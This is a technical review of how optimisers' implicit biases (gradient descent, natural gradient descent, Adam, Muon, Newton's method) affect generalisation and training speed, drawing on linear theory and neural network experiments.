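GD has a lower bias term than NGD when r is above about −0.55, and a higher one when r is below that. Amari and colleagues proved that GD always has the lower bias term when r is 0 or more, that NGD has it when r is −1 or less, and that there is a single crossover in between. Its position depends on the input variances and the number of parameters per example. If half the directions have one variance and half another, with two parameters per example, the crossover is at exactly −1/2, however far apart the variances are.

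Close to the crossover, neither GD nor NGD is the best choice, because the best P is Σ^r itself. NGD can beat GD even when high-variance input directions contribute more to the labels than low-variance ones. At r = −0.7, for example, a direction with 100 times the variance of another still contributes about four times as much to the labels.

### Noisy labels

Suppose each label contains random noise with variance σ². A model that fits the training data perfectly also fits the noise, which adds a vector u to its parameters, where Xu equals the list of noise values. This adds an error of u·x to the prediction on a new input x, and the average square of that error is uᵀΣu. Of all the vectors u that fit the noise, NGD ends at the one with the smallest uᵀΣu, because Σ is the inverse of its preconditioner. This is true for any noise values and any teacher.

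Oravkin and Rebeschini (2021), in *On Optimal Interpolation In Linear Regression*, proved that the variance term under NGD is the lowest of all perfect fits for any finite n and d. This covers perfect fits that no preconditioner would reach. Amari and colleagues computed its limit as n and d grow together with γ parameters per example:

σ² / (γ − 1)

The variance term falls from 10σ² at 1.1 parameters per example to σ² at 2 and σ²/10 at 11, so a model with many more parameters than examples can fit the noise with almost no harm to its predictions.

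NGD's advantage here requires P to match the inputs, but P need not match the teacher. When noise dominates the error, NGD is therefore the better choice even for a teacher that suits GD. In the example, noise adds 0.68σ² to GD's error and 0.50σ² to NGD's. Averaged over the teachers (1, 0) and (0, 1), the errors are 0.80 + 0.68σ² for GD and 1.25 + 0.50σ² for NGD, so NGD has the lower average error once σ² exceeds 2.5.

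Amari and colleagues found that a model too simple to represent the teacher behaves much as if the labels were noisy. Suppose part of the label, with variance m, depends on features that the model never receives and that are independent of those it does. The model cannot predict this part, so it adds m to the error, and it also does the same damage as label noise of variance m. At two parameters per example, these effects together add 2m to the error under NGD and at least 2m under any other preconditioner. Amari and colleagues expect the same to hold for other kinds of mismatch between model and teacher, but they proved it only for missing features.

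### Between gradient descent and natural gradient descent

If the teacher has no preferred direction, GD minimises the bias term and NGD minimises the variance term. Amari and colleagues therefore studied three ways of moving gradually from one preconditioner to the other, with α running from 0 for GD to 1 for NGD:

- αΣ⁻¹ + (1 − α)I
- (αΣ + (1 − α)I)⁻¹
- Σ^(−α)

The variance term falls steadily as α rises in all three. The bias term rises steadily in the first, and in the other two it has been proved to rise over a range of α that depends on the inputs. At some noise levels, the total error is therefore lowest at an intermediate α.

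Practitioners already use similar compromises. The matrix (αΣ + (1 − α)I)⁻¹ corresponds to damping, which adds a multiple of the identity to the Fisher matrix before inverting it, usually for numerical stability. The matrix Σ^(−α) with α = 1/2 resembles the square root in Adam. Damping and the square root may therefore improve the solution, although people adopted them for other reasons.

In the example, the best preconditioner for the two teachers of length 1 is P = I + σ²Σ⁻¹. When σ² = 2.5, its average error is 2.28, compared with 2.50 for both GD and NGD. Varma and Hassibi found the same form, I + cΣ⁻¹, for large models whose teacher parameters are normally distributed with equal variance in every direction. Their c is σ²/(1 − n/d) for n examples and d parameters, with inputs scaled so that σ² measures noise relative to signal. The best choice moves towards NGD as the noise grows and as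 n approaches d.

Choosing wrongly between GD and NGD can increase the error without limit. Oravkin and Rebeschini analysed models with two parameters per example, where half the input directions have one variance and half have another. The table applies their formulas to a teacher with no preferred direction and an average squared length of 1, with σ² = 1. It shows the error beyond the noise in new labels.

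| Input variances | GD | NGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 and 0.01 | 5.10 | 1.25 |
| 1 and 0.0001 | 50.0 | 1.25 |
| 100 and 1 | 10.1 | 26.3 |
| 10,000 and 1 | 100 | 2,501 |

(The paper prints GD's variance term for this case with an extra σ². That must be a slip, because GD and NGD would then differ even when all inputs vary equally, so the table leaves it out.)

The second and fourth rows have the same condition number, 100, and differ only in the scale of the inputs. In the fourth row, this makes the signal a hundred times stronger relative to the noise. The shape of the loss surface is therefore not enough to tell which method will generalise better.

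Oravkin and Rebeschini also worked out the best perfect fit for any noise level, among solutions that depend linearly on the labels and don't use the values of the teacher or the noise. NGD reaches it if training starts at the best linear estimate of the teacher from the noisy labels, instead of at zero. That estimate does not fit the data perfectly, and NGD fits the rest of the labels with the least possible damage. In the example with σ² = 2.5 and a label y, the starting point is (0.2, 0.1)y and NGD adds (0.125, 0.25)y. The sum, (0.325, 0.35)y, is exactly the solution that P = I + σ²Σ⁻¹ reaches from zero. Information about the teacher can enter through the starting point as well as through P, so a preconditioner that suits the task from one starting point may not suit it from another.

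Stopping at (0.2, 0.1)y would be better still. The average error there is 1.65, compared with 2.28 for the best perfect fit, because the model fits only part of the noise. GD passes through this point halfway along its path, while the lowest error on NGD's path is 1.88. The two methods tie if they train to the end, but GD is better if each stops at its lowest error. Amari and colleagues proved that the variance term grows throughout training for every fixed preconditioner. They also observed that early stopping can favour GD even when NGD has the lower error at the end.

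Varma and Hassibi looked beyond preconditioners to training methods that minimise measures of parameter size other than θᵀP⁻¹θ. One is the sum of the parameters' absolute values, which favours solutions with many zeros. They compared it with the Euclidean norm on a teacher in which only 30% of the parameters are non-zero. With little noise (a standard deviation of 0.3, when the teacher's parameters have variance 1), the sum of absolute values gave the lower error for some ratios of examples to parameters. With more noise (0.7), it gave much higher error than the Euclidean norm, which was close to the best possible. A bias that matches the teacher can therefore generalise worse than one that doesn't, because noise adds more error when it is fitted with only a few non-zero parameters.

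### Where the input covariance comes from

NGD's advantage on noisy labels depends on knowing Σ, the covariance of the whole population of inputs. The obvious estimate, XᵀX/n from the training inputs, brings training back to GD's solution, and a line of algebra shows why. This estimate has no inverse when d is larger than n, so people add a small multiple of the identity, which gives P = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ up to scale. Then

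P Xᵀ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀ = Xᵀ (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The right-hand side consists of weighted sums of the training inputs, so each step is also a weighted sum of them, as in GD. In the example with λ = 1, P has entries 1/3 and 5/6 on the diagonal and −1/3 off it. This is far from the identity, but P still maps (2, 1) to (1/3, 1/6), which points in the same direction.

Unlabelled inputs can improve the estimate of Σ without any extra labelling. Amari and colleagues showed that the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√ψ, where ψ is the number of unlabelled inputs per parameter, so halving the error takes four times as many inputs.

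Assumptions about the structure of the inputs can also help. Oravkin and Rebeschini estimated the covariance from the training inputs alone with the graphical lasso, which assumes that most pairs of inputs are unrelated once the others are known. They chose the noise level using held-out data. In their examples, this solution was almost as good as the one that used the true covariance and noise level. But the assumption suited these examples, whose inputs were unrelated to one another, and Oravkin and Rebeschini offer no guarantee for a general covariance.

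### New inputs from a different source

The choice of covariance matters more when new inputs are distributed differently from the training inputs (covariate shift). The error from fitting noise depends on how much the new inputs vary in each direction, so the matrix to invert is the covariance of the new inputs. Suppose the new inputs in the example have covariance diag(1, 4) instead of diag(4, 1). Noise then adds 0.32σ² to the error under GD, 1.06σ² under NGD with the old covariance, and 0.24σ² under NGD with the new covariance.

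Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, looked for the best method, including methods that do not fit the training data perfectly. They assume that the teacher lies inside a known ellipsoid, and judge a method by its error on the worst teacher in it. Up to a constant factor, no method improves on an ordinary least-squares estimate multiplied by a suitable matrix A. They call A a preconditioner, though it acts on the estimate and not on each gradient. A can be computed efficiently from the covariance of the training inputs, the covariance of the new inputs and the shape of the ellipsoid.

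The matrix A has to balance two sources of error. Keeping more of the estimate in a direction adds noise, while keeping less loses signal. Suppose two directions have equal training variance, the teacher has length at most 1, and keeping a fraction a of the estimate in a direction adds a²/2 of error from noise if the new inputs vary there. If the new inputs vary in only one direction, the worst-case error is (1 − a)² + a²/2, which is smallest at a = 2/3. If they vary equally in both, the error from noise doubles, but the worst loss of signal stays the same because a teacher of length 1 cannot lie fully in both directions at once. The best fraction is then 1/2. So the best treatment of a direction can depend on where else the new inputs vary, even with the same teacher and training data.

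The earlier result that the best P for noise-free labels does not depend on the input covariance assumes that the user knows the teacher's covariance. In that case, the best linear estimate is best for every distribution of new inputs at once. If the user knows only the ellipsoid, the worst teacher varies with the distribution of new inputs, and so does the best method.

Liu and colleagues then examined SGD that makes one pass through the data with a shrinking learning rate. It behaves roughly like an A that keeps the estimate in the directions of largest training variance and discards it in the others. If the variance of the kth direction falls as k^(−q), with q above 1, SGD comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible error for a wide class of shifts, without any information about the new inputs. This holds as long as the teacher does not put too much of its signal in low-variance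 directions and the new inputs do not vary too much in directions that the training inputs barely cover. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, widens the range of teachers for which the result holds.

So one method can be nearly optimal over a broad family of problems without being adjusted for each. This is consistent with the finding that the best A depends on the new inputs, because the guarantee concerns how fast the worst error falls as the number of examples grows. A method tailored to one problem may still have a lower error on that problem.

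### Preconditioners that change during training

All the formulas for θ̂ assume a fixed P, whereas Adam and Muon recompute P at every step. Amari and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover many adaptive methods.

With a single training example, Adam still fits the theory. The gradient in the two-parameter example is always a multiple of (2, 1), and Adam divides each entry by its own typical size, so both parameters move by the same amount. For the teacher (1, 0), training ends at (2/3, 2/3), as it does with the fixed preconditioner Σ^(−1/2). With several examples, the gradient's direction changes during training, and so do Adam's scaling factors. The endpoint then depends on the path, and in general no preconditioner chosen in advance reproduces it.

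*Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime* (2026) studies methods that pass the gradient through a nonlinear function before each step, such as gradient clipping, which limits the gradient's size. It proves that these methods converge to a perfect fit at an exponential rate. In general, though, which perfect fit they reach depends on the learning rate. Two runs with the same optimiser, data and starting point can therefore have different test errors because of the learning rate alone, so the optimiser has no single built-in preference to compare with the teacher.

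Even for a fixed P, these results are exact only for linear models. Yoshida and Nitanda apply the same family of preconditioners, powers of the input covariance, to small neural networks. In these networks, the features change during training and algebra alone no longer determines which power is best.

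## Do neural network experiments show that the bias must match the task?

A neural network learns its own features, the intermediate quantities it computes from the input, so researchers have to test experimentally whether a preconditioner must match its task. In most of these experiments, they decide where the signal lies and then check which optimiser does best.

### Student networks that copy a teacher

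Amari and colleagues tested their linear predictions on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They trained a teacher network on half of the training data, then trained a two-layer student to reproduce the teacher's outputs on the other half. They compared GD with an approximation of NGD that estimated the Fisher matrix from 100,000 unlabelled images. They measured test error once training error had fallen below 0.2% of its starting value, so both optimisers fitted the training data almost perfectly.

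They varied three properties of the task, with five runs per setting:

- Label noise. The teacher and the student each had 80 hidden units, and the student trained on 1,024 examples. More noise in the labels raised the test error under both optimisers, but it rose faster under GD.
- A teacher too complex for the student. The teacher was a 20-layer image network. The longer it had trained before the student copied it, the better NGD did relative to GD, and NGD eventually had the lower error.
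- Misalignment. The teacher was the student's own starting network with its parameters shifted in a direction set by F^r, where F is the Fisher matrix. Lowering r from 0 to −1 moves the shift towards directions that have little effect on the output, and as r fell, NGD began to beat GD.

Linear theory predicts all three trends, and the experiments also matched two of its finer predictions. At some noise levels, a preconditioner between those of GD and NGD had a lower error than either, and NGD's error moved closer to GD's when Amari and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix from fewer unlabelled images.

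This is good evidence that the linear results carry over in direction, at least to small networks trained with squared error on another network's outputs. It is weaker evidence about alignment, because Amari and colleagues call their way of creating misalignment a "rather superficial" analogy with the linear case. They also warn that results from linear models do not always hold for neural networks.

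### What whitening removes

*Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) argues that whitening the inputs, or using a second-order method such as Newton's, can reduce or prevent generalisation. The proof applies to any network whose first layer connects every input to every unit and starts from random weights with no preferred direction.

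1. Every GD update to the first layer is a combination of training inputs. Its effect on the layer's response to another input depends only on inner products between the two inputs.
2. The trained network therefore depends on the inputs only through K, the table of inner products between all pairs of examples. K records how similar the examples are to one another.
3. Whitening rescales the inputs so that they vary equally in all directions. If there are at least as many input dimensions as examples, the whitened examples all have the same length and lie at right angles to one another, so K is the identity matrix. Two pictures of a seven are then no more alike than a seven and a three.

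Whitening the training and test inputs together in this regime makes the network's test predictions no better than guesses. If the whitening transformation comes from the training inputs alone, the network can still interpolate between training examples, but its deeper layers learn nothing about how the inputs are related.

Whitening does less damage when there are more examples. Wadia and colleagues counted how many numbers are enough to describe everything about the inputs that the network can use. With 10 input dimensions and 20 examples, their formulas give 155 numbers before whitening and 100 after. With 1,000 examples, they give 9,955 and 9,900. Whitening removes 55 numbers in both cases, one for each distinct entry of the 10-by-10 covariance matrix.

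But losing information does not always reduce accuracy. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, a preconditioner computed from the training inputs leads to the same endpoint as GD, so whitening with those inputs does not reduce final accuracy, even though it turns K into the identity. With fewer parameters than examples, there is only one optimum, and whitening doesn't change its predictions.

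In that second case the harm comes from stopping early. GD learns high-variance directions first, but on whitened inputs it learns all directions at the same speed. If the high-variance directions carry signal and the others carry noise, GD without whitening has learned mostly signal when training stops. This example, from Wadia and colleagues, rests on an assumption about the task. If the signal lay in the low-variance directions instead, whitening would help. In their experiments, second-order methods with strong regularisation trained faster and sometimes generalised better than GD.

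### Moving the signal from strong directions to weak ones

Yoshida and Nitanda extended the proof to any preconditioner P on the first layer. The network then depends on the inputs only through the products xᵀPx′, so P defines the similarity between inputs. The same kernel describes preconditioned linear regression.

They studied the powers P = Σ^p of the input covariance. A direction with variance v contributes to the similarity in proportion to v^(p+1). If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, its relative weight is:

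| p | Nearest familiar method | Weight of the high-variance direction relative to the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sharpness-aware minimisation | 10,000 |
| 0 | GD | 100 |
| −1/2 | Adam | 10 |
| −1 | NGD, or whitening | 1 |
| −2 | None | 0.01 |

They also proved how this affects a feature that the network learns. Their model is a single neuron that outputs a weighted sum of its inputs when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The label depends equally on every input direction once the inputs are rescaled to vary equally, so the neuron can reach the lowest possible loss by responding to any direction. Raising p shifts the neuron's sensitivity towards the high-variance directions. Suppose two directions have variances 4 and 1, and the neuron starts with a sensitivity of 0.01 to each. The high-variance direction ends up, according to their formulas, with 99.9% of the neuron's squared sensitivity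 at p = 0, 98.8% at p = −1/2, 50% at p = −1 and 0.1% at p = −2.

The loss, which is also the average loss over new inputs, is the same in all four cases. The theorem therefore proves that the preconditioner determines which feature the neuron learns, but it doesn't show that any choice is better. Performance would differ only on a task where learning one direction gives better results than learning another.

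Yoshida and Nitanda built two such tasks, each with ten input directions and a label that depends on only one of them. In the task they call High, that direction has variance 10 and the other nine have variance 0.1. In Low, the variances are swapped. They trained a two-layer network with 256 hidden units on 200 noisy examples for 10,000 steps, using p between 0 and −2 in the first layer and plain gradient descent in the second. They repeated every run with ten random seeds.

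The order of the preconditioners reversed between the two tasks. In High, larger p gave a lower test error at all five noise levels, so GD did best. In Low, smaller p did best. The pattern held when the networks were compared at the moment the training error first equalled the noise variance, so differences in training speed do not explain it. It also appeared with AdaHessian, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step by an estimate of the curvature, except that training diverged in Low at p = −2.

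This is the clearest support for the claim that a preconditioner must match its task, because Yoshida and Nitanda fixed the direction of the signal before training and so measured the match separately from performance. The tasks are extreme, though, because all of the signal lies in one direction and no other direction has the same variance.

Label noise also has a different effect here than in linear regression, where it favours NGD whatever the teacher is. In these experiments, more noise widened the gap between the values of p in both tasks, and in the High task it favoured GD. The linear result applies to models that have more parameters than examples and fit the noise exactly. With 200 examples and only ten inputs, a network can fit noise only by combining inputs nonlinearly, and emphasising the nine irrelevant directions probably gives it more ways to do so.

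### When two clues disagree

Yoshida and Nitanda next compared seven established optimisers on altered MNIST images. They added faint noise specific to each digit's class, so a network could predict the label from either the digit or the noise. The digit lies mainly in high-variance directions, while the noise stands out mainly in low-variance ones. At test time they made one of the two clues misleading.

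Sophia-H, AdaHessian, L-BFGS and K-FAC approximate p = −1 by estimating curvature in different ways. K-FAC comes closest because it uses the full covariance of each layer's inputs. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) takes the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which resembles a mixture of p = 0 and p = 1.

| Optimiser | Approximate p | Accuracy when only the digit is reliable | Accuracy when only the noise is reliable |
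|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 1 | 67.3% | 36.3% |
| GD | 0 | 61.1% | 47.8% |
| Adam | −1/2 | 49.7% | 68.6% |
| Sophia-H | −1 | 37.1% | 71.5% |
| AdaHessian | −1 | 36.4% | 74.0% |
| L-BFGS | −1 | 36.2% | 66.2% |
| K-FAC | −1 | 21.6% | 88.7% |

Every optimiser scored above 99% on ordinary validation images, where both clues were reliable, so validation accuracy was almost no help in choosing between them. Yet the choice of optimiser changed accuracy on the altered images by up to 52 percentage points.

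Some reversal was certain as soon as the optimisers differed in which clue they followed. When the clues disagree, a network that follows the digit gets the first test right and the second wrong, so a gain on one test is nearly always a loss on the other. For every optimiser in the table, the two accuracies add up to between 102% and 118%. The more informative results are the size of the differences between optimisers and their order, which follows p almost exactly, with only L-BFGS out of place. Changing p within AdaHessian alone had the same effect. As p fell from 1 to −2, accuracy dropped from 75.8% to 17.3% in the first test and rose from 23.7% to 85.8% in the second.

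A similar experiment on CIFAR-10 gave a much weaker result. Yoshida and Nitanda kept the high-variance part of each photograph, replaced the low-variance part with class-specific noise, and trained a three-layer convolutional network. GD with random batches scored 81.9% when the photograph was reliable and 9.9%, about chance, when the noise was. K-FAC did the opposite, scoring 18.6% and 76.1%, though its results varied by about 15 points between runs. AdaHessian, which should behave roughly like K-FAC, scored 53.4% and 10.1%, worse than Adam on both tests. The paper describes these results as consistent with those on MNIST, but only K-FAC did better when the noise was reliable. An optimiser's approximate p is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in a convolutional network.

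### Reusing a network on a second task

People often train a network on one task and reuse it on another. Yoshida and Nitanda imitated this with two synthetic tasks. In the first, the signal lay in a direction with either the highest or the lowest variance, and in the second it lay at the opposite extreme. They trained the whole network on the first task, froze its first layer, and fitted only the second layer to the second task.

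On the first task, the best p usually depended on where the signal was, as before. On the second, p = −1 gave the lowest error in both versions. A preconditioner that treats all directions alike tends to keep features that the first task didn't need. This fits the claim that the bias must match the task if "the task" includes later tasks, but it also shows that one fixed choice can be best in two opposite situations. Yoshida and Nitanda suggest that the result favours second-order methods for pretraining large models, but that extrapolates a long way from a synthetic problem with a two-layer network.

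If the best preconditioner depends on the signal's direction, a user would want to find that direction before training. Yoshida and Nitanda tried to do this by measuring how strongly the outputs of randomly initialised networks correlate with the labels along each input direction. In High and Low, the direction carrying the signal scored nearly twice the median. On the altered MNIST images, the highest-variance direction scored several times higher than any of the other 14 directions they sampled, out of 784 in total. The scores varied between random networks by more than their average, so the method needs many networks. The method might eventually help users choose a preconditioner, but Yoshida and Nitanda have not yet shown that choosing p this way improves results on a task where they did not already know the answer.

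### Learning patterns one at a time or all together

Muon does not belong to the family Σ^p, because it recomputes its preconditioner from the gradient at every step. Theorists study a simplified version that leaves out momentum and sets every non-zero singular value of the gradient to 1. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* that simplified Muon learns the components of a task at equal rates, and Dragutinović and colleagues compared this with the known behaviour of GD.

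Both analyses include a two-layer network with no nonlinearity, whose overall map is the product of two weight matrices. The map it has to learn splits into independent components with strengths s. Starting from a small value σ₀, GD learns a component along an S-shaped curve:

σ(t) = s / (1 + (s/σ₀ − 1) e^(−2st))

Under simplified Muon, σ(t) grows as t² until it reaches s, then stops. If two components have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.001, GD has learned 98% of the strong component and 2% of the weak one after 1.5 units of time. It doesn't learn half of the weak component until time 3.5. Simplified Muon has learned all of the weak component and a quarter of the strong one at time 1, and it finishes the strong one at time 2. The two methods measure time differently, so only the order in which they learn the components can be compared. GD therefore spends a long stretch of training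 with a network that uses only the strongest pattern, while simplified Muon skips that stage.

Whether the stage is useful depends on what the strong and weak components are. Vasudeva and colleagues studied classes of unequal size, where the weak components belong to the rare classes. In one example, three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. GD takes nearly twice as long to learn 90% of the rarest class's component as it takes to learn 90% of the most common class's, while simplified Muon finishes learning the rarest class's component first. Both methods reach the same solution in this linear model, so Muon has an advantage only if training stops early.

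Their experiments with real networks show the same thing. They trained image networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which common classes had 20 times as many examples as rare ones. They compared Muon with Signum, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and with a version of gradient descent that has momentum and steps of fixed length. All three methods had similar accuracy on the common classes, but Muon was more accurate on the rare ones, especially early in training.

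Vasudeva and colleagues call this better generalisation because their test weights all classes equally. A user who expects new data to have the same mix of classes as the training data would gain less.

### Coloured digits and a spurious pixel

Another experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues seems to contradict one by Dragutinović and colleagues. Both concern a spurious clue, one that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

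Vasudeva and colleagues coloured MNIST digits so that colour matched the digit in 99% of training images. When they tested the network on digits with the opposite colours, Muon did better than the two comparison methods, again mostly early in training. Earlier work had similarly concluded that GD's preference for simple patterns makes networks rely on spurious clues.

Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each image of a digit, at a position that depended on the digit, and trained a small convolutional network on these images with either SGD or Muon. The SGD network learned to recognise the digit and relied on the pixel only later, while the Muon network began using the pixel much sooner. At the end of training, when the digit and the pixel indicated different labels, the SGD network mostly followed the digit and the Muon network mostly followed the pixel.

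They then changed the brightness of the pixel. When it was dim, SGD reached a higher accuracy than Muon on ordinary digits without the pixel. When it was bright, Muon did better. Results were similar when only 90% or 95% of training images had the pixel, provided that the test images had a misleading one. (On images without any pixel, all the optimisers then came close to perfect accuracy.)

The coloured digits fit this pattern. Vasudeva and colleagues found that colour accounts for the largest components of their images, and the shape of the digit for smaller ones. Colour is therefore like a bright pixel, a spurious clue strong enough for GD to learn first. A dim pixel is a weak clue that GD learns later and Muon learns straight away. The mechanism is the same across the experiments, but the strength of the misleading clue differs, as the claim about matching predicts.

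The pixel experiment is less relevant to practice because Dragutinović and colleagues scored each optimiser at the point in training where it did best on clean digits. A user who had clean test images and could stop training at that point would hardly have a problem with spurious clues. The paper also explains the results by the "strength" of each clue over time, but it assumes that strength follows curves like those of the linear theory rather than measuring it directly. It converts these curves into predicted accuracies and finds that they resemble the real ones. The pixel's brightness is the only measure of strength that the experiment controls independently.

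### Tasks with a shared rule

A bias toward learning strong patterns first may also help a network find a rule that applies everywhere. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with a routing task. Seven input sources each encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in their own way, and seven output sources each had to return the same four target vectors. All routes passed through one shared hidden layer. Training paired each input source with only two of the output sources, which covered 14 of the 49 possible pairs.

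Networks trained with SGD and simplified Muon both fitted the 14 training pairs perfectly, but only the SGD network also gave the right answer on the 35 pairs it had never seen. The results differed because, under gradient descent, a representation that serves many routes grows faster than one that serves few, since all those routes contribute to the same gradient. The network therefore learns a single shared solution. Simplified Muon removes this advantage by giving every component the same step, and the network memorised the pairs instead. Its hidden layer was spread over many directions, while the SGD network's used about four, the minimum that the task needs.

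A second test used a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, and the full version of Muon. The transformer had to continue sequences that count around a cycle of eight numbers in equal steps. Dragutinović and colleagues trained it on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and tested it on −2. The network trained with SGD handled −2 nearly as well as 2, while those trained with Muon, Adam and AdamW did poorly.

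However, SGD's advantage was fragile. To their credit, Dragutinović and colleagues list the changes that removed it:

- replacing the squared error with cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models
- adding layer normalisation, which rescales the values passed between layers
- adding the fully connected layers that ordinary transformers have between attention layers
- making each attention head smaller

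After any of the first three changes, neither SGD nor Muon learned the unseen step reliably, and with smaller heads SGD struggled to learn it. Real language models use cross-entropy, layer normalisation and fully connected layers, so the experiment gives little reason to expect SGD to find shared rules in them. However, it shows that a network can fail to learn a shared rule because of the optimiser, even when the architecture can represent the rule and the training loss is low.

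### Evidence for broad advantages

The experiments so far build a difficulty into the task to see which optimiser fails. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, used more ordinary tasks and found that Muon did better in nearly every comparison. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer (ViT-S) on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and two language models of 124 and 354 million parameters on web text. They tuned each optimiser separately, with the same training budget.

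They then tested the vision models on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, and the language models on text with typing errors. To see how well the features transferred, they froze the vision models and trained only a new final layer to recognise satellite images, food, flowers or cars. They fine-tuned the language models on sets of instructions. The table shows some of the results. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better.

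| Test | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, corrupted photographs, accuracy | 31.9% | 28.5% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S, corrupted photographs, accuracy | 49.2% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| ResNet-18, cars, accuracy | 52.5% | 49.2% | 53.0% |
| ViT-S, cars, accuracy | 40.4% | 44.8% | 46.4% |
| 124-million-parameter model, text with typing errors, perplexity | – | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| 354-million-parameter model, text with typing errors, perplexity | – | 33.6 | 31.9 |

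Muon's lead over SGD on ResNet-18 is small, and SGD was slightly better on blurred and digitally degraded photographs. Ruan and colleagues left SGD out of the language experiments because it does not train such models effectively, and they trained the larger language model only once with each optimiser. They also matched the training budget instead of the loss reached, so part of Muon's lead may come from reaching a lower loss on the same budget. Still, the direction of the effect was the same across two kinds of data and three kinds of architecture.

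These results do not conflict with the failures that Dragutinović and colleagues found, because Ruan and colleagues did not plant a spurious clue, and ignoring weak patterns would not help a network in their tests. In their theoretical model, each class has a component that it shares with related classes and one of its own. Both help to identify the class, so learning them evenly is an advantage. Ruan and colleagues prove that, at the same training loss, Muon separates the classes by a wider margin than Adam, and by a wider margin than GD unless the loss is extremely small.

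The results on reusing features also only appear to disagree, because the experiments tested reuse in different ways. In the routing and cycle tasks, the network had to handle new cases without further training, which requires a single shared rule. Ruan and colleagues trained a new final layer, or the whole network, on each new task. With further training, a network can use whichever of its existing features suit the new task, so it helps to have kept many. Networks trained with Muon kept more. By one measure of how many directions a network's internal representations use, ViT-S averaged 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam. This agrees with Yoshida and Nitanda's finding that p = −1, which also treats all directions alike, is best for transfer.

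### How often do rankings reverse?

Nearly all the reversals in optimiser rankings come from tasks that researchers designed to produce them. Yoshida and Nitanda moved the signal from the strongest direction to the weakest, and Dragutinović and colleagues brightened a pixel until the ranking changed. These experiments show that the best optimiser depends on the task, but not how often that dependence matters.

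In an unplanned result from Ruan and colleagues, SGD beat Adam on ResNet-18 but lost to it on ViT-S, although the training photographs and the tests were the same. The optimiser's bias therefore has to suit the network as well as the data, so a definition of alignment that refers only to directions in the data leaves out part of what determines which optimiser does better.

In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026) found that Muon had a lower validation loss than AdamW on a small language model, but AdamW did better on a vision transformer of matched size trained on CIFAR-10. They suggest that Muon's even updates help when a network needs many directions at once, and can be unnecessary or harmful when a few are enough. They describe the comparison as directional evidence only. It also doesn't separate the effect of images from that of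 the particular dataset or model, and Ruan and colleagues found Muon ahead of Adam on a larger vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

Muon's lead in the more ordinary tests does not show that reversals are rare, either. Ruan and colleagues' largest model has 354 million parameters, and their tests reward features that survive corruption or transfer to new tasks. Spurious clues surely exist in real training data, as when a medical scan carries the mark of the scanner that made it, but these experiments do not measure how many are weak enough that a model trained with SGD ignores them and one trained with Muon learns them. Estimating that would require comparing the optimisers on many tasks that were not chosen to favour one of them, with every optimiser tuned equally well on each task.

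## Can one optimiser train faster on every workload?

Two optimisers may reach equally good solutions while one gets there much sooner, and speed is the main reason people look for new optimisers. A preconditioner chosen in advance must match its task, so one that shortens training on some tasks lengthens it on others. This trade-off need not apply when the optimiser computes its preconditioner as it trains.

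### Fixed and computed preconditioners

The earlier valley, L = ½(100a² + b²), has curvature 100 along a and 1 along b. Each step of gradient descent (GD) with learning rate η multiplies the error in a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. At the best learning rate, 2/101, both errors shrink by a factor of 99/101 per step, so GD takes about 345 steps to reduce them a thousandfold. GD with the fixed preconditioner P = diag(1/100, 1) needs one step.

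Swapping the curvatures gives L = ½(a² + 100b²). GD behaves exactly as before. The fixed preconditioner shortens the steps along a, where they should now be long, and the preconditioned problem has curvatures 1/100 and 100. Its condition number is therefore 10,000, and training takes about 34,500 steps even with the best learning rate. Newton's method measures the curvature first, so it uses diag(1/100, 1) on the original valley and diag(1, 1/100) on this one.

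| Method | Steps, curvatures 100 and 1 | Steps, curvatures 1 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GD, best learning rate | 345 | 345 |
| Fixed P = diag(1/100, 1) | 1 | 34,500 |
| Newton's method | 1 | 1 |

Newton's method beats GD on both valleys, and would do so on any valley of this kind, whatever its steepness or orientation. This does not contradict the no free lunch theorem. Newton's method uses derivatives, which the theorem leaves out, and the set of bowl-shaped quadratics is not closed under permutation. At three evenly spaced points, the values 1, 0, 1 lie on a bowl, but shuffled to 0, 1, 1 they lie on an arch.

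Newton's method can fail when the loss is not bowl-shaped. The function x⁴/4 − x²/2 has minima at 1 and −1 and a peak at 0. From x = 0.1, Newton's method steps to −0.002, almost onto the peak, because it goes to the flat point of its fitted quadratic even when that quadratic curves downwards. From the same point, GD moves towards the minimum at 1. So computing P during training replaces an assumption about which directions are steep with one about the general shape of the loss, and far more problems satisfy the second kind.

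Large models are too big for exact curvature measurements, so Adam and Muon build a preconditioner from the gradients they already have.

### When only the spread of curvatures is known

GD can also solve both valleys quickly if its designer knows which curvatures to expect, even without knowing which direction is steep. A first step with learning rate 1/100 removes the error in the steep direction, and a second step with learning rate 1 removes the error in the other. But if the problem has a third direction with curvature 50, the two steps multiply the error there by (1 − 0.5)(1 − 50), which makes it about 24 times larger.

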